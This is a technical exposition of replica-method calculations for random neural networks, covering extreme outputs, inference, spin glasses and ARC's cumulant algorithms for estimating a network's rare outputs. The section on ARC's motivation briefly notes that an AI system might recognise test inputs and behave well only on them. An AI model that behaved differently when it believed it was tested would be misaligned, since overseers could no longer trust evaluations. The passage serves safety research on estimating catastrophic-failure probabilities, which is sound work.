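The Gaussian description is correct in one limit, which is easiest to derive for a network with one hidden layer. At the saddle point $\Sigma^{(1)}_{ab}=\beta^2$, and the two terms of the action that contain $Q^{(1)}$ cancel. This leaves

$$S = N^{(1)}\log\mathbb{E}\exp\Big[\frac{\beta^2}{2}\Big(\sum_a\sigma(u_a)\Big)^2\Big] - N^{(0)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q^{(0)}|I\big),\qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}\big(0,Q^{(0)}\big).$$

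Expanding the logarithm to first order in $\beta^2$ gives

$$S\approx\frac{\beta^2}{2}N^{(1)}\sum_{a,b}K_{ab} - N^{(0)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q^{(0)}|I\big),\qquad K_{ab}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u_a)\sigma(u_b)\big].$$

$K_{ab}$ is the kernel for inputs with overlap matrix $Q^{(0)}$. A Gaussian random function with covariance $N^{(1)}K_{ab}$ has exactly this action at every $\beta$. For the network, the next term is of order $\beta^4$ and involves averages of products of up to four activations. (In a linear network the higher terms contribute nothing to the quenched average, because they vanish faster than $n$ as $n\to0$.)

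If the two layers have comparable widths, small $\beta$ means that the inputs are still close to random draws from the prior. Solving the saddle-point equations to first order gives an overlap between two sampled inputs of

$$q^{(0)}\approx\beta^2\,\frac{N^{(1)}}{N^{(0)}}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)]\big)^2,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

which is $\beta^2/4$ for a ReLU network with equal widths. For an even activation function such as the cosine, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)]$ is zero. The output is then the same for $x$ and $-x$, so there is no preferred direction.

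The approximation is more useful when the hidden layer is much wider than the input. If $N^{(1)}/N^{(0)}$ grows while $\beta^2N^{(1)}/N^{(0)}$ stays fixed, the higher terms become negligible, but the first-order term remains comparable to the penalty at the input, so the overlaps can be large. The most negative outputs of a Gaussian landscape with these widths are of order $\sqrt{N^{(0)}N^{(1)}}$, so each hidden neuron's contribution has to shift by only about $\sqrt{N^{(0)}/N^{(1)}}$. This shift vanishes as the hidden layer widens, so the Gaussian process describes even the extreme inputs.

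In this limit, existing results on Gaussian landscapes apply to the network. *Classical Particle in a Box with Random Potential* (Fyodorov and Sommers) derives the replicated action of a particle in a Gaussian landscape, confined by a parabolic potential and a spherical box. This action has the same $\log\det Q$ term and sum of the covariance function over pairs of replicas as the network's. Replica symmetry can break in such landscapes at low temperature, and how it breaks depends on how quickly the correlations decay with distance. For a particle held at a fixed distance from the origin, the formula gives the free energy of the spherical spin glass, whose energy is a sum of products of $p$ components with random coefficients, for various $p$.

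The Hermite expansion of the activation function gives the corresponding spin glass explicitly. On the sphere $|x|^2=N^{(0)}$, the kernel is $\sum_m m!\,a_m^2\,q^m$, and an interaction among groups of $m$ components has covariance proportional to $q^m$. So the degree-$m$ part of $\sigma$ contributes a random interaction among $m$ components of the input. The linear part favours one direction, and the quadratic part gives a spherical Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model.

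Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine and Fyodorov studied what changes when the number of hidden neurons is proportional to the input dimension. Their landscape is

$$\mathcal{H}(x) = \frac{\mu}{2}|x|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i(k_i\cdot x),$$

with $M/N$ fixed, random vectors $k_i$, and independent random functions $\phi_i$ whose statistics do not change if one shifts their argument. Their simplest example, $\phi_i(z)=\gamma_i\cos(z+\theta_i)$, is a network with one hidden layer, cosine activations, random biases $\theta_i$ and readout weights $\gamma_i$. They derived the lowest energy with replicas, at zero temperature and for any curvature $\mu$. In Winer and Hanin's convention the Gaussian prior plays the part of a parabolic potential with curvature $1/\beta$, so lowering the temperature also weakens the confinement.

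They also calculated the average number of critical points, where the gradient is zero. In the Gaussian landscapes they compare with their model, this number grows exponentially with $N$ only if $\mu$ is below a threshold that depends on a single number computed from the covariance. In their model with $M/N$ finite, the result depends on the whole distribution of the second derivative $\phi''$. If $\phi''$ can take any real value, as it can when the amplitudes $\gamma_i$ are unbounded, the average number grows exponentially at every $\mu$. If $\phi''$ has a lower bound, there is again a threshold. These averages may not describe a typical landscape, because rare draws can dominate them, but they show that a Gaussian function with the same covariance can have different average properties from the model.

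### Inferring an input from an output

Before 2025, physicists had applied replica methods to deep networks with frozen random weights to study a different problem, inferring a network's input from its output. *Multi-Layer Generalized Linear Estimation* (Manoel, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) considers an input with independent random components that passes through a network with known weights, possibly with noise at each layer. An observer sees only the output, a vector whose length is proportional to $N$. Bayes' rule gives a posterior distribution over inputs, whose normalising constant is the partition function. The weights and the observed output are both frozen.

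Manoel and colleagues derived multi-layer approximate message passing, an algorithm for this task. It keeps an estimate and a variance for each component of the input and of the hidden layers, and refines them by exchanging information between neighbouring layers. Its accuracy in layer $\ell$ depends on the overlap $m^{(\ell)}$ between the true activations and the estimated ones. In large networks, the state evolution equations predict how $m^{(\ell)}$ and a dual variable $\hat m^{(\ell)}$ change from one iteration to the next. One starts with overlaps near zero, computes the dual variables in all layers, uses them to update the overlaps, and repeats. This resembles the zipper method, but here each round also predicts the progress of the algorithm on a particular network. The fixed points are the stationary points of a replica-symmetric free energy.

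In one example from Manoel and colleagues, the network has an input of plus and minus ones, a hidden layer that keeps only the sign of each weighted sum, and a linear output with very little noise. For networks with 2,000 units per layer, the measured errors matched the predictions. When the hidden layer is twice as long as the input, a simpler method that reconstructs the hidden layer on its own needs about 0.48 observations per hidden neuron. The multi-layer algorithm performs better because it uses the correlations between hidden neurons. In some cases, the output contains enough information to determine the input, but the algorithm does not find it. Manoel and colleagues call these cases hard because they knew of no faster method that does better in the single-layer problem.

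Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, used the same kind of calculation to measure how much information each layer carries about the input. Their replica formula reduces computing the entropy of layer $\ell$ to finding a stationary point of a function of $4\ell$ variables. It covers Gaussian weights and other random matrices whose statistics do not change under rotations. They compared the formula with two methods that estimate entropy from samples, using two layers of 1,000 neurons, a case in which they had proved the formula for large networks. Both methods overestimated the entropy for linear and saturating activations. For ReLU, the sampling estimates grew with the scale of the weights as fast as in a linear network, while the replica formula gave half that rate, as expected when half the neurons are switched off.

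To apply the formula during training as well, they trained only the singular values of each weight matrix and kept its random singular vectors fixed. In linear networks, where the exact answer is known, the formula's error stayed small throughout training and shrank as the width grew from 100 to 1,500. In nonlinear networks, they assumed the formula remained valid. The information that hidden layers carried about the input mostly fell during training, with no clear link to how well the network generalised.

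Mathematicians have proved much of this theory. Chen and Xia (2021), in *Free energy of multi-layer generalized linear models*, proved a formula for the free energy of networks with any number of layers and Gaussian weights. Their proof requires bounded inputs and bounded, smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. *Graph-based Approximate Message Passing Iterations* (2021) proves the state-evolution equations that Manoel and colleagues had derived heuristically.

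The inference problem is easier than the search for extreme inputs because its replica-symmetric solution is correct. If the observer knows the true distribution of the inputs and the noise, then the true input is statistically the same as a sample from the posterior. The overlap between two posterior samples therefore has the same distribution as the overlap between a posterior sample and the true input. This is the Nishimori condition. In their review, Gabrié and colleagues give it as the reason replica symmetry holds when a learner's assumptions match the process that generated the data.

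The condition also means that, averaged over possible outputs, the posterior samples are ordinary inputs, so the mean squared activation in each layer is the same as for a random input, and one overlap and one dual per layer are enough. Winer and Hanin's problem has no true input to recover. The Gibbs distribution favours inputs that would almost never occur by chance, so both the lengths of the activation vectors and their overlaps can change, and nothing guarantees replica symmetry.

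Winer and Hanin presented their work as a proof of concept for applying replicas to networks with frozen weights. Their preprint discusses Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine and Fyodorov's landscape but does not cite the 2017 and 2018 papers on inference. Those papers had already used frozen weights and layered pairs of overlaps and duals. Winer and Hanin's new step was to use the network's own output as the energy at any depth, and to keep full matrices $Q^{(\ell)}$ and $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ so that replica symmetry could fail. They published the calculation in *Physical Review E* in January 2026. Chen and Xia's proof relies on the Nishimori condition, so it does not extend to this calculation.

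## Inputs that produce extreme outputs

The replica-symmetric equations have an exact solution for linear activations and can be solved numerically for other activation functions. The solutions give the typical output at each $\beta$, the probability that a random input produces such an output, and the similarity between the inputs that produce it.

### Deep linear networks

A network with $\sigma(u) = u$ computes $H(x) = v\cdot x$, where the vector $v$ depends on all the weights. The function $\beta H(x) + |x|^2/2$ then has a single minimum, which guarantees replica symmetry.

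In the last hidden layer, $\Lambda^{(L)} = 0$ and $\Gamma^{(L)} = \beta^2$. Whenever $\Lambda^{(\ell)} = 0$, the integral over $t$ gives

$$\log\phi_\ell(z,g) = gz + \tfrac12 c^{(\ell-1)}g^2 .$$

Its first derivative with respect to $z$ is $g$, which has mean square $\Gamma^{(\ell)}$, and its second derivative is zero. The backward equations therefore give $\Lambda^{(\ell-1)} = 0$ and $N^{(\ell-1)}\Gamma^{(\ell-1)} = N^{(\ell)}\Gamma^{(\ell)}$. Repeating this down to the input gives $\Lambda^{(\ell)} = 0$ and $\Gamma^{(\ell)} = \beta^2N^{(L)}/N^{(\ell)}$ in every layer.

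In the forward direction, a neuron's activation has mean $z + c^{(\ell-1)}g$ and variance $c^{(\ell-1)}$ for given $z$ and $g$. So $c$ keeps its input value of 1 in every layer, and $q^{(\ell)} = q^{(\ell-1)} + \Gamma^{(\ell)}$. The solution, which Winer and Hanin obtain from the action, is

$$c^{(\ell)} = 1, \qquad q^{(\ell)} = \beta^2\sum_{j=0}^{\ell}\frac{N^{(L)}}{N^{(j)}} .$$

With equal widths, three hidden layers and $\beta = 1$, the values are as follows.

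| Layer | $q$ | Cosine between two sampled inputs, $q/(1+q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hidden 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Hidden 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Hidden 3 | 4 | 0.80 |

Each sampled input is the sum of a shared part and a random part. The random part keeps the same length per neuron in every layer, while the shared part grows, so the activations become more alike with depth. At $\beta = 0$ there is no shared part, and the cosine between activations is zero in every layer. Narrow layers add the most to the overlap, because layer $j$ contributes in proportion to $1/N^{(j)}$.

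One can check these values without replicas. As with no hidden layer, the sampled inputs are Gaussian with mean $-\beta v$ and variance 1 in each direction. Hence $q^{(0)} = \beta^2|v|^2/N^{(0)}$ and $q^{(1)} = \beta^2|W^{(1)}v|^2/N^{(1)}$. Write $v = W^{(1)T}a$, where $a$ depends only on the later layers. Multiplying by a transposed weight matrix preserves the squared length on average, so $|a|^2$ and $|v|^2$ are both close to $N^{(L)}$, which gives the right $q^{(0)}$. For the first hidden layer, the average over $W^{(1)}$ is

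$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|W^{(1)}W^{(1)T}a\big|^2 = |a|^2\Big(1 + \frac{N^{(1)}}{N^{(0)}} + \frac{1}{N^{(0)}}\Big).$$

The last term vanishes at large width, and dividing by $N^{(1)}$ gives the two terms of the replica formula. If $v$ were independent of $W^{(1)}$, only the term $N^{(1)}/N^{(0)}$ would be present. The extra term arises because $v$ tends to align with the directions that $W^{(1)}$ stretches. Winer and Hanin did this calculation with random-matrix methods and got the same result as the replica method at large width.

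### From energy to probability

The mean output is $E = -\beta N^{(L)}c^{(L)}$. For a linear network with equal widths $N$, $E = -\beta N$ and $\log Z = N\beta^2/2$, the same as with no hidden layer.

$Z$ is also the average of $e^{-\beta H(x)}$ over inputs drawn from the prior. Let $P(E)$ be the probability that such an input has an output near $E$. The dominant contribution to $Z$ is $P(E)\,e^{-\beta E}$ at the typical energy, so

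$$\log P(E) \approx \log Z + \beta E = -\frac{N\beta^2}{2}.$$

An output of $-Ne$ is typical at $\beta = e$, so a random input produces one with probability of about $e^{-Ne^2/2}$, as expected for a Gaussian output with variance $|v|^2 \approx N$. For $N = 200$ and $e = 1$, the probability is about $4\times10^{-44}$. Random sampling would almost never find such an input, but in a linear network one can compute $v$ and move the input in the direction $-v$.

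For other networks too, $\log P(E)$ is $N$ times a function of $E/N$. Its slope with respect to $E$ is $\beta$, so the mean output at every $\beta$ determines the probabilities.

### Shaped activations

In a linear network with equal widths, $q^{(L)} = (L+1)\beta^2$. As the depth grows at fixed $\beta$, all the sampled inputs come to have nearly parallel activations in the last layer. To get a limit in which they stay distinct, Winer and Hanin keep $\beta^2L$ fixed. They also use an activation function that approaches a linear one as the network gets deeper,

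$$\sigma(z) = z + \frac{\psi z^3}{3L}.$$

Researchers call such activations shaped. For $\psi = -1$, the activation is the first two terms of the Taylor series of $\sqrt L\tanh(z/\sqrt L)$. Each layer is slightly nonlinear, but the effects of $L$ layers add up to a finite change. The width goes to infinity first, then the depth.

The overlaps now vary smoothly with the relative depth $t = \ell/L$. Write $\lambda = L\Lambda$ and $\gamma = L\Gamma$ for the rescaled duals. For equal widths, expanding the replica-symmetric equations in $1/L$ gives

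$$c' = 2\psi(c+q)c + \lambda c^2, \qquad q' = 2\psi(c+q)q + 2\lambda cq + \gamma c^2,$$

$$\lambda' = -4\psi(c+q)\lambda - 2\psi c\gamma - c\lambda^2, \qquad \gamma' = -2\psi(c+q)\gamma - 2\lambda c\gamma - q\lambda^2,$$

with $c = 1$ and $q = 0$ at the input, and $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = \beta^2L$ at the output. Winer and Hanin eliminate the duals, which leaves two coupled second-order equations for $q/c$ and $\log c$. (Their preprint's action for this limit has a distance term that is too large by a factor of 2. The equations above reproduce the linear solution when $\psi = 0$.)

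At $\beta = 0$ the duals vanish, and $c = 1/(1-2\psi t)$. For $\psi = -0.2$, $c$ falls from 1 at the input to 0.71 at the output. At $\beta^2L = 1$, solving the equations numerically gives a lower final $c$ of about 0.62 and a final $q$ of about 0.37, whereas a linear network would have $c = q = 1$. When $\psi$ is negative, the activation function is flatter away from zero. Selecting for a negative output pushes neurons into these flatter regions, which shrinks the differences between sampled inputs. Winer and Hanin find that $q$ grows with $\beta$ in general, but that the effect on $c$ reverses if $\psi$ is positive.

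### Tanh networks and the sampling check

For tanh networks, the variance $c^{(L)}$ has to be computed numerically, but its limits are simple. At small $\beta$ it equals the mean squared activation of a random input. With equal widths this is 0.39 for one hidden layer, 0.24 for two and 0.17 for three, and the mean output starts out as $-\beta N$ times these values. At large $\beta$ the output levels off because the activations lie between $-1$ and 1. The output cannot be lower than minus the sum of the absolute readout weights, which is about $-0.80N$, so $c^{(L)}$ cannot exceed $0.80/\beta$.

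Winer and Hanin compared the predicted energies with samples from 50 random tanh networks of width 200, at several depths and values of $\beta$. They describe the sampler as a Monte Carlo method in one place and as stochastic gradient descent in another. The energies agreed closely with the theory, which supports the saddle-point equations and the zipper iteration that solves them. However, only $c^{(L)}$ enters the energy directly, so the comparison does not test the predicted overlaps layer by layer. Winer and Hanin point out that the comparison works only where the sampler can move freely among the low-energy inputs. When the Gibbs distribution splits into separate regions, a sampler can get stuck in one.

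### Adversarial examples

Winer and Hanin study extreme outputs partly because of adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that radically change a trained network's prediction. They cite earlier theoretical work showing that such changes very probably exist in untrained ReLU networks too.

In the linear network, this can happen without training. Moving an input by a distance $d$ along $v$ changes the output by $d\,|v| \approx d\sqrt N$. A typical output is of size $\sqrt N$, so a move of length 1 is enough to cancel or double it. For $N = 10{,}000$, that move is 1 per cent of the input's length. In high dimensions, many tiny changes to the components can add up to a large change in the output.

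The inputs in Winer and Hanin's theory are much further away. At $\beta = 1$ the common part of the sampled inputs is $-v$, which is as long as a typical input. The theory describes the most extreme outputs anywhere under the prior, not the worst output close to a particular image. Studying the latter would require adding a term to the energy that keeps $x$ near a chosen starting point. Experiments on an untrained network can establish that this kind of sensitivity does not require training, but not whether a trained classifier is vulnerable for the same reason, because training changes the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

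### A baseline for feature visualisation

The second motive is feature visualisation, in which researchers search for an input that maximises a neuron's preactivation to interpret what the neuron has learned. In an untrained network, a hidden neuron's preactivation has the same statistics as the output of a shallower network, apart from a factor of $\sqrt N$. Winer and Hanin therefore describe their calculation as a kind of null model for such searches.

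The baseline is high. In a linear network, a neuron with a typical preactivation of 1 can reach about $\sqrt N$ on an input of the usual length, or 100 for $N = 10{,}000$. Different maximising inputs also resemble one another, with a cosine of 0.5 at $\beta = 1$ in the example above. A very strong response is therefore not evidence that a neuron has learned a feature, and neither is finding similar inputs in repeated searches. Comparing a real network with this baseline would require matching its architecture and the way the search favours natural-looking images, because the theory assumes fully connected layers and a Gaussian prior.

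Winer and Hanin argue that their results should survive a small amount of training. The average of $Z^n$ is exponential in $N$ for every $n$, so only an exponentially small fraction of random networks have a free energy that differs appreciably from the typical one. They conclude that the theory would fail only if training reached this small set of networks.

Networks that are very rare under random draws can be very close to typical ones. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, $H(x) = w\cdot Wx$, with all widths equal to $N$. The gradient of the output with respect to $W$ is the matrix $wx^T$. Suppose that one gradient step on a single input adds a multiple of this matrix whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 1. The length of $W$ is about $\sqrt N$, so for $N = 10{,}000$ this changes $W$ by 1 per cent. The step also adds a vector of length $\sqrt N$ to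 $v = W^Tw$, which doubles $|v|^2$. The probability of an output near $-Ne$ then rises from about $e^{-Ne^2/2}$ to about $e^{-Ne^2/4}$, so one small gradient step can produce a network that the theory of random weights doesn't describe.

### Estimating the output of one given network

The replica calculation predicts only self-averaging quantities. For a particular linear network, it gives the length of $v$ but not its direction. Similarly, it gives the typical size of a network's average output over random inputs, but not the value or sign of that average, which depend on the network's weights. In a ReLU network with four hidden layers, the last-layer activations for two random inputs have a cosine of 0.68, so 68 per cent of the mean squared output, averaged over networks, comes from this average, which is the same for every input.

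In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), including Winer, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimate this average for a given set of weights. The standard method is to run $M$ random inputs through the network and average the outputs, which gives a mean squared error of $1/M$ times the output's variance. Wu and colleagues instead follow the approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network.

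They describe each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure departures from one. The version of the algorithm that stops at second order works as follows.

1. Start with the input distribution, which has mean $\mu = 0$ and covariance $C = I$.
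2. At each weight matrix, replace $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and $C$ with $WCW^T$. This step is exact.
3. At each activation function, treat the preactivations $u_i$ as Gaussian. Compute each neuron's new mean and variance with one-dimensional integrals, and approximate the covariance of two different neurons by $\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u_i)]\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u_j)]\,C_{ij}$.
4. At the output, return $\mu$.

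The weights here are known numbers, unlike in the kernel recursion. Each preactivation is approximately Gaussian because it is a sum of many weakly correlated activations that vary with the input.

To improve the accuracy, Wu and colleagues keep cumulants up to order $K$. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once are difficult because they do not shrink with width as the others do. For example, the variance of a neuron stays of order 1, while the covariance of two different neurons is of order $1/\sqrt N$. The algorithm therefore also tracks the cumulants of powers of the activations and, for odd $K$, one number that summarises the next order. With these additions, the mean squared error falls as $1/N^K$. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the error stopped falling with width.

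The amount of computation also rises with $K$, because a table of $K$th-order cumulants has $N^K$ entries. For polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $N^2/\varepsilon^2$, the same as sampling. A version that stores the tables in factorised form takes time proportional to only $N/\varepsilon^2$, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/N^2$. They conjecture that the algorithm's error grows with depth like $(L/N)^K$, while the error of sampling, relative to the output's variance, does not depend on depth.

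They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion random inputs per network to establish the true means. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the factorised versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers and $K = 4$, they did worse than sampling. Choosing the inputs more evenly than at random, a standard improvement on sampling, reduced sampling's error by a factor of at most about 10. However, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often run slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

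ARC also set up a public contest to find better methods. In the first phase, the networks had width 256 and 32 layers, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive.

### Rare events

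The algorithm's advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function in a network of width 256 with one that equals 1 if the preactivation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is the probability that the preactivation exceeds 3. Drawing about 5,700 samples takes as much compute as running their algorithm with $K = 3$. If the probability is below 1 in 5,700, sampling is worse than guessing zero. The algorithm had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, around 2 in a million. It remained more accurate than the other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller, beyond which no method was much better than guessing zero.

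Fitting a Gaussian to sampled preactivations gave larger errors, mainly because it ignored the third-order cumulants. Estimating these cumulants from samples reduced the errors, but not as much as computing them from the weights.

These events are still far more common than the ones in the replica calculation. A threshold of 3 is a few standard deviations away at any width. In a linear network of width 256, an output of $-N$ is 16 standard deviations away and has a probability of about $10^{-56}$. An expansion around a Gaussian is unreliable that far from the mean. The replica method can describe such outputs, but only for a typical network.

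### Why ARC wants such estimates

ARC aims to estimate the probability that an AI system will do something catastrophic. Testing on N random inputs cannot measure a failure rate much below 1/N. ARC adds that an intelligent system may recognise test inputs and behave well on them, in which case even a huge number of tests would be misleading. A calculation based on the weights does not require a failure to occur during a test.

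ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a system's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. One would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see it happen. But about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives the probability of the catastrophe.

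The estimates are also differentiable with respect to the weights, so one could train a network to lower its estimated probability of failure, even if no failure occurred in training. Wu and colleagues tried training on such estimates in a small case, where a network with hidden layers of width 8 learned to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates have a consistent bias, whereas the random errors of sampling tend to cancel over many steps.

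All the accuracy guarantees are for random weights. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and there are far too many to track them all. ARC hopes to record which ones matter as training creates them and pass this information to the estimator as advice. In a personal account of ARC's research, Winer explains why analysing only the finished network might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour, and the same might be possible for a network's weights. Winer also writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

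## Replica symmetry and replica symmetry breaking

The solutions so far assume that every pair of distinct replicas has the same overlap, so the matrix $Q$ has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. This assumption is natural because permuting the replicas leaves the action unchanged. But a symmetric equation can have solutions that lack its symmetry. For example, replacing $x$ with $-x$ leaves the equation $x^2 = 1$ unchanged but swaps its solutions, $1$ and $-1$.

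In *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, Bordelon, Shan and colleagues describe a case in which replica symmetry is a safe assumption. Suppose that each replica is a fixed vector plus independent noise. In high dimensions the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another and to the fixed vector, so every pair of replicas has nearly the same overlap. A linear network fits this description at any temperature because its Gibbs distribution is a single Gaussian centred on $-\beta v$, so it cannot break replica symmetry. With no hidden layer, $\beta = 1$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the overlap between two sampled inputs has mean 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.017.

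### A negative entropy

In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the symmetric assumption gives

$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z = \log 2 + \mathbb{E}\log\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z) + \frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q)^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $q$ solves the cavity equation $q = \mathbb{E}\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z)$. At low temperature almost every spin is frozen, and the equation gives $1 - q \approx \sqrt{2/\pi}/\beta$. Substituting this into the formula leaves

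$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z \approx \sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\beta - \frac{1}{2\pi}.$$

The coefficient of $\beta$ is minus the energy per spin, so the energy per spin is about $-0.798$. The constant term is the entropy per spin, about $-0.159$. With this entropy, a system of 100 spins would occupy about $e^{-16}$, or one ten-millionth, of a configuration. A system of discrete spins always occupies at least one configuration, so the formula must be wrong at low temperature.

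### Stability of the symmetric solution

In 1978 de Almeida and Thouless found a more direct sign of the failure. They made some overlaps slightly larger than $q$ and others slightly smaller, and calculated how the action responds to second order. The symmetric solution is stable against such changes only if

$$\alpha = \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4(h + \beta\sqrt q\,z) \le 1 .$$

Here $h$ is the strength, in units of the temperature, of an external magnetic field that favours $+1$ for every spin. It also enters the equation for $q$, which becomes $q = \mathbb{E}\tanh^2(h+\beta\sqrt q\,z)$.

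With no field, $\alpha$ equals the slope $\chi$ that separates ordered from chaotic deep networks, when the activation function is $\sigma(u) = \tanh(\beta u)$ and the weights have variance $1/N$. In the network, $\chi$ is the factor by which a small squared difference grows from one layer to the next, and in the spin glass, $\alpha$ is the factor by which the mean squared effect of a small disturbance grows as it passes from one spin to the others.

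When $\beta$ is below 1, we have $q = 0$ and $\alpha = \beta^2 < 1$, so the solution is stable. Just above $\beta = 1$, expanding the equations gives $\alpha \approx 1 + \frac43 q^2$, so the solution is slightly unstable. At low temperature, $\alpha$ grows like $0.53\beta$. A field can restore stability because it holds the spins in place, so they respond less to one another.

Stability is necessary for a solution to be correct, but it may not be sufficient. Whether it is sufficient for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model in a field was an open question for decades. Toninelli proved some twenty years ago that replica symmetry fails wherever $\alpha$ exceeds 1, according to *The quantum Almeida-Thouless line in the self-overlap-corrected quantum Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026). Lopatto (2026) proved the converse, that the symmetric formula is correct wherever $\alpha$ is at most 1, in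 *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*. Lopatto also notes that the analogous condition does not always mark the boundary in models whose energy includes products of more than two spins, since other researchers have found counterexamples.

Kusuoka and Nakajima (2026), in *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved that when $\alpha$ is below 1, the overlap between two samples differs from $q$ by about $1/\sqrt N$. They also formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean. The variance of the overlap contains a factor $1/(1-\alpha)$, so the fluctuations grow as $\alpha$ approaches the boundary at 1.

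### Parisi's matrix

Parisi's solution divides the replicas into groups. Take six replicas in two groups of three, with an overlap of 0.8 within a group and 0.2 between groups:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.8 & 0.8\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 1 & 0.8\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

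Each replica can be paired with two others in its own group and three in the other group. A randomly chosen pair therefore has an overlap of 0.8 with probability 2/5 and of 0.2 with probability 3/5. For $n$ replicas in groups of size $m$, the probability of the larger overlap is $(m-1)/(n-1)$.

The replica method then takes the limit $n \to 0$, and the probability becomes $1-m$. This lies between 0 and 1 only if $m$ does, so the "group size" $m$ is now a fraction. A group of fractional size is hard to picture, but $m$ is simply the probability that two independent samples from the Gibbs distribution have the smaller overlap.

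A second step divides each group into subgroups. Winer and Hanin give the example of 12 replicas in two groups of six, each split into two subgroups of three. The probabilities of the three possible overlaps, from largest to smallest, are 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. Parisi continued the subdivision without limit.

Even one step improves the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick result considerably. Set the overlap between groups to 0 for simplicity and call the overlap within a group $q$. The $m$ replicas in a group then feel the same random Gaussian field, while different groups are independent. Averaging over the field and letting $n$ go to 0 gives

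$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z = \log2 + \frac1m\log\mathbb{E}\cosh^m(\beta\sqrt q\,z) + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\big[(1-q)^2 - m q^2\big].$$

As $m$ goes to 0, this becomes the symmetric formula. For $m$ between 0 and 1, one chooses $q$ and $m$ to minimize the right-hand side. At low temperature the best choice is $m \approx 0.82/\beta$. The following table gives the resulting energy and entropy per spin at zero temperature, next to those of the symmetric and complete solutions.

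| Form of $Q$ | Energy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | $-0.798$ | $-0.159$ |
| One step, with no overlap between groups | $-0.769$ | $-0.032$ |
| Parisi's complete solution | $-0.763$ | 0 |

### The function q(x) and the overlap distribution

With many steps, the matrix is easier to describe by a function $q(x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. In the one-step example, $q(x)$ is 0.2 for $x$ below $m$ and 0.8 above it. Each further step adds another jump, and with infinitely many steps, parts of $q(x)$ can become a smooth curve.

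The inverse function $x(q)$ is the probability that two samples have an overlap of at most $q$. Its derivative is the overlap distribution $P(q)$. A flat part of $q(x)$ therefore corresponds to a single overlap that occurs with positive probability, and a rising part to a continuous range of overlaps. If $q(x)$ is constant, $P(q)$ is one spike and the system is replica symmetric. If $q(x)$ is a step function with $k$ jumps, the system has $k$-step replica symmetry breaking. If $q(x)$ has a continuously rising part, the system has full replica symmetry breaking. With no external field, the configurations $s$ and $-s$ have the same energy, so every overlap also occurs with the opposite sign. Physicists usually ignore this duplication.

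Parisi's formula for the free energy uses the probability distribution $\mu$ whose cumulative function is $x(q)$. In a form equivalent to Lopatto's, it is

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z = \min_\mu\Big[u_\mu(0,h) + \log 2 - \frac{\beta^2}{4}\Big(1 - \int_0^1 q^2\,\mu(dq)\Big)\Big].$$

The integral is the mean squared overlap. One finds the function $u_\mu(t,y)$ by starting from $\log\cosh y$ at $t=1$ and solving

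$$\partial_t u + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\Big[\partial_y^2u + \mu([0,t])\,(\partial_y u)^2\Big] = 0$$

backwards to $t = 0$. This equation is the continuous version of the averages of $\cosh^m$ in the one-step formula. Each level of grouping adds a Gaussian field and has its own $m$, which here is $\mu([0,t])$. The distribution that gives the minimum is the Parisi measure.

### Many minima and few dominant regions

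The overlap between two independent samples from the Gibbs distribution can take different values when the distribution divides into separate regions, each around a low-energy valley. If the regions have weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that add up to 1, the two samples fall in the same region with probability $\sum_k w_k^2$.

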